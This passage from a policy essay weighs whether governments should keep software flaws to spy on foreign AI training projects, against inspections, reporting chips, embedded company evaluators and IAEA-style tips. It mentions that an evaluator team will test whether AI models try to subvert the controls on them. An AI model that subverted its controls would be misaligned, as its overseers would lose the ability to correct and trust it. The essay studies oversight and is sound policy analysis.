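Another rule would let the agency keep any flaw, but only for a fixed time. At RAND's yearly rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw while the agency holds it would be about 3% with a six-month limit, compared with 16% over three years. If AI has raised the yearly rate to 44%, the chance would be 25% over six months and 83% over three years. Six months is long enough to watch a 100-day training run, but too short for the longer spying that a well-hidden project might require.

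However, a time limit does little to reduce the total risk if the agency replaces every flaw it discloses. An agency that always holds ten flaws should expect about the same number of rediscoveries each year, whether it keeps each one for six months or three years. The six-month limit still benefits the public, because the agency would disclose about twenty flaws a year instead of three or four. To reduce the risk, the rule must also cap how many flaws the agency holds at once.

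Officials will ask for extensions, so it matters what happens when nobody decides. Under the American charter, a flaw stays secret until the board chooses to disclose it. Under an expiry rule, the flaw would be disclosed unless the agency won a new vote to keep it secret.

### Known flaws and human sources

Lawfare's *Bellovin, Blaze, Clark, and Landau on Law Enforcement, CALEA, and Software Vulnerabilities* summarises a related proposal for the police. The four researchers argued that requiring internet services to support wiretaps, as American telephone companies must, would create security risks for everyone, and that the FBI could wiretap suspects with zero-day exploits instead. Exploits use flaws that already exist, whereas a wiretap interface deliberately adds a new one.

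That reasoning is stronger for flaws the maker already knows about, because an agency that uses them keeps nothing secret from the people who could fix them. A government could report every flaw it finds and keep using each one until the target installs the patch. Phones get patched much sooner than power equipment, so this policy leaves the government with better access to a data centre's cooling and electricity than to its engineers' messages. That makes the policy more useful for sabotage than for finding out what a model is for.

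It would also give the government a reason to want slow repairs. The NSA's director is a member of Gold Eagle, which collects reports of unfixed flaws. If companies learned that the agency was using flaws they had reported to hack people, many would stop reporting.

Using human sources leaves no software exposed. An informant can explain what a code name means, and can work inside a building whose computers have no internet connection. But recruiting one can take years, and a rival may feed the informant false information. The informant also takes the greatest risk, and the agency still needs secure computers to communicate with its sources. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources in about two years. Some investigators blamed a traitor, while others thought China had hacked the system the CIA used to communicate with them.

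### Guarding the flaws that remain

A government that keeps some exploits can at least make them harder to steal. An agency should prevent any single employee from copying the whole collection. It should also log access well enough to identify stolen tools the same day they are taken, which the CIA could not do after the Vault 7 theft.

Contractors need similar rules. In the Trenchant case, the thief led the investigation, so contracts could also require a company to tell the government as soon as it suspects a theft and to hand the investigation to outsiders.

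For each flaw it keeps, the agency could also write its report to the product's maker in advance, then send it within hours if it suspected the exploit had been stolen. The agency might lose a working source to a false alarm, but waiting for proof would give a thief time to use the exploit.

Disclosure should be automatic once the agency sees someone else using the flaw. The charter gives the board one business day to reconsider in that case, but lets it keep the flaw secret. The best objection to automatic disclosure is that the agency may be watching the other group and learning from its attacks, which a patch would interrupt. By then, though, the group has victims. An automatic rule would give the agency a reason not to look for other users, so overseers should require it to look.

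Overseers need to know when an agency wants to use a flaw for a new purpose. An agency that kept a flaw to read a laboratory's files should need new approval before using it to interfere with the laboratory's work. Congress could require the government to publish how many flaws it holds at the end of each year, including those it bought and others exempt from review. A rival that learned the United States held 40 flaws would still not know which products contained them.

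### Inspectors and reporting chips

Inspectors do not need secret flaws. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting declared data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. To check what the chips are doing, Scher and Thiergart propose that the operator register every job and that inspectors verify some of the entries, for example by rerunning part of a job in a data centre both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

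The lower the legal limit on training runs, the larger the share of a site's chip-hours inspectors must account for. The 1,000 MW site from the earlier example would hold about 714,000 H100-class chips, and the 200 MW run would use a fifth of them for 100 days. Inspectors could rule out that run by accounting for a little more than 80% of the site's chip-hours. But a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs only about 290 chips for the same period, so to rule it out they would have to account for 99.96%.

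Inspectors could also restrict what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can answer users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth, but it can't efficiently join a large training run. The limit on outside bandwidth would have to be tight, since methods such as DiLoCo have already reduced the traffic that training requires.

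Chips could also report their own location, which would spare the host some visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away but not closer. However, anyone who extracts the key can send replies from another machine and move the real chip anywhere.

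The researchers' warning about wiretaps applies to these chips too. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in Greece used the interception functions of a phone switch to listen to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. A chip that only signs its location poses a fairly modest risk, but some designs would also save copies of the chip's memory for inspectors, which a spy would badly want. Scher and Thiergart also say that the vast majority of the methods they discuss, though not physical inspections, need years of research and development.

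### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two American companies began to admit outsiders to study their models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them. METR can disclose that Anthropic has required redactions, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on information the public can't see.

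OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own safety tests, and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

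Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. For instance, Apollo's staff can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

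Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing matters especially for monitoring a race, because a foreign government would most want to know about unreleased models.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, but a bank can't ask its government examiners to leave. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to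 pay for their work. The company aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them.

A Chinese official would have further reasons for doubt. The companies chose the evaluators, who mostly study whether models behave safely rather than whether a state is keeping a promise. Nobody has announced a similar arrangement that would let Americans into a Chinese laboratory. Even so, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is public, so a foreign government has less need to spy to learn it. The same kind of arrangement could serve a treaty if both governments chose the evaluators and the companies could not dismiss them.

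### How nuclear inspectors use intelligence

The IAEA relies on both the consent of the states it inspects and espionage by other states. Under its statute, member states should give it any information they judge helpful, and they sometimes pass on what their spies have found. The agency compares a tip with satellite images, its own earlier measurements and the accused state's declarations. If the tip seems credible, it asks the state for an explanation and then for access to the site. Its inspectors take samples, and the director general reports the results to the agency's board, which can refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

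The system can confirm good tips and expose bad ones. In 2018, Israel publicly identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not accounted for. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the agency documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's experts soon found that the documents were forged.

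For AI, the main advantage of an inspection is that it is a much safer response to a doubtful tip than sabotage. In the earlier hypothetical example, nearly a third of the suspects with incriminating files were innocent. An inspector could clear many of them, and the government that supplied the tip would not have to publish its evidence. That government might still expose its source, because the host could infer from a request to see hall 4 on a particular date roughly which document had leaked.

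Computation leaves less evidence than uranium does. Uranium particles remained at Turquzabad after Iran emptied the warehouse, but an operator can delete a training run's files in minutes, and the chips look the same afterwards. A tip would therefore lead to a useful inspection only if tamper-resistant job records already existed. Inspectors of AI training would also have to recognise forged chat messages, which is harder than spotting the wrong official's name on a forged letter supposedly from Niger.

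Information should flow mainly from intelligence agencies to an AI inspectorate, not back. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations' weapons inspectors in Iraq as cover for its own eavesdropping. That gave Iraq a good argument against letting inspectors back in. China would have the same argument against an AI inspectorate that sent its laboratories' secrets to Washington.

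### When a state refuses all access

In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two suspicious sites in North Korea after the United States supplied satellite images of them. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced it would leave the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The inspectors could not force their way in, but the refusal alerted the world thirteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test, whereas a secret AI project might leave only months of warning.

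Refusing an inspection is stronger evidence of a forbidden training run when a treaty has made inspections routine, because fewer innocent states then refuse. In the earlier example, a satellite alarm left 60 guilty cases and 380 innocent ones. Suppose 90% of the guilty refuse an inspection. If no treaty requires inspections and 80% of the innocent also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of a forbidden run only from 14% to 15%. If inspections are routine and only 10% of the innocent refuse, the probability rises to 59%.

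Scher and Thiergart think countries could verify many AI agreements, but only with some participation from the monitored states. Without it, outsiders still have satellites, customs records, defectors and whatever their spies can steal. They can also restrict the supply of chips, which doesn't require knowing what anyone is computing but doesn't work against a state that already owns enough. The case for hacking with zero-days is strongest when the monitored state won't participate, because the other methods are least effective then.

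### A break-even test

A simple inequality helps to compare the gain from keeping one flaw with the harm. Retention pays if

*q* × *v* > *p* × *h*

Here *q* is the yearly chance that the flaw gives the government a timely warning it would not otherwise have had, and *v* is the loss that such a warning prevents. The yearly chance that the flaw leaks or that someone else finds it is *p*, and the average harm when that happens is *h*.

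Suppose *p* is 10% and *h* is $5 billion. Keeping the flaw then costs an expected $0.5 billion a year. If *q* is 1%, the warning has to avert a loss of more than $50 billion. These numbers are illustrative, and the answer changes a great deal with each of them:

| Change to the example | Loss the warning must avert |
|---|---|
| None | $50 billion |
| Chance of a timely warning is 0.1% instead of 1% | $500 billion |
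| Chance of leak or rediscovery is 44% instead of 10% | $220 billion |
| Average harm is $0.5 billion instead of $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Escalation adds $1 billion a year to the cost | $150 billion |

The $5 billion figure may well be too high. NotPetya, which did an estimated $10 billion in damage, was one of the worst attacks on record, and many rediscoveries end with the maker quietly fixing the flaw. If only one in twenty rediscoveries led to a $10 billion attack and the rest did no harm, the average damage per rediscovery would be $0.5 billion.

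The costs should also include the risk of escalation, because the target may discover the intrusion and respond. A 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion crisis adds $1 billion a year in expected costs, twice as much as the leaks do in the original example. Nobody can measure that chance, but even a very small one matters for a crisis this expensive.

Supporters of monitoring will reply that $50 billion is small compared with the danger. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a warning that lowered the chance of losing one year's output by one percentage point would be worth $1 trillion. A 0.05% yearly chance of getting such a warning would be enough to break even. On these assumptions, almost any flaw is worth keeping.

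But a rival that gets hold of a shared flaw may use it to steal an advanced model from the country that kept the flaw secret. Suppose a leak or rediscovery has a 10% chance of causing a loss as large as the one a warning would avert. Since the chance of a leak or rediscovery is itself 10% a year, the chance of such a loss is 1% a year, the same as the chance of a timely warning. The two cancel, leaving retention with a net cost of the ordinary $0.5 billion a year, however large the stakes are. If a leak or rediscovery has only a 1% chance of causing such a loss, retention breaks even when a warning would avert a loss of about $56 billion.

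The kind of flaw therefore matters more than the size of the catastrophe. Keeping a flaw in the target's own scheduling program does almost no harm to others, so even a small chance of a warning can justify it, unless the risk of escalation is too high. For an iPhone flaw, the decision depends on whether the rival is more likely to be caught through it or to benefit from it.

The test also becomes harder to pass as the stockpile grows. An agency that already has two ways into a laboratory gains little from a third. If the third flaw raises the chance of a timely warning by 0.1 percentage points but carries the full $0.5 billion yearly cost, keeping it passes the test only if the warning would avert a loss of more than $500 billion.
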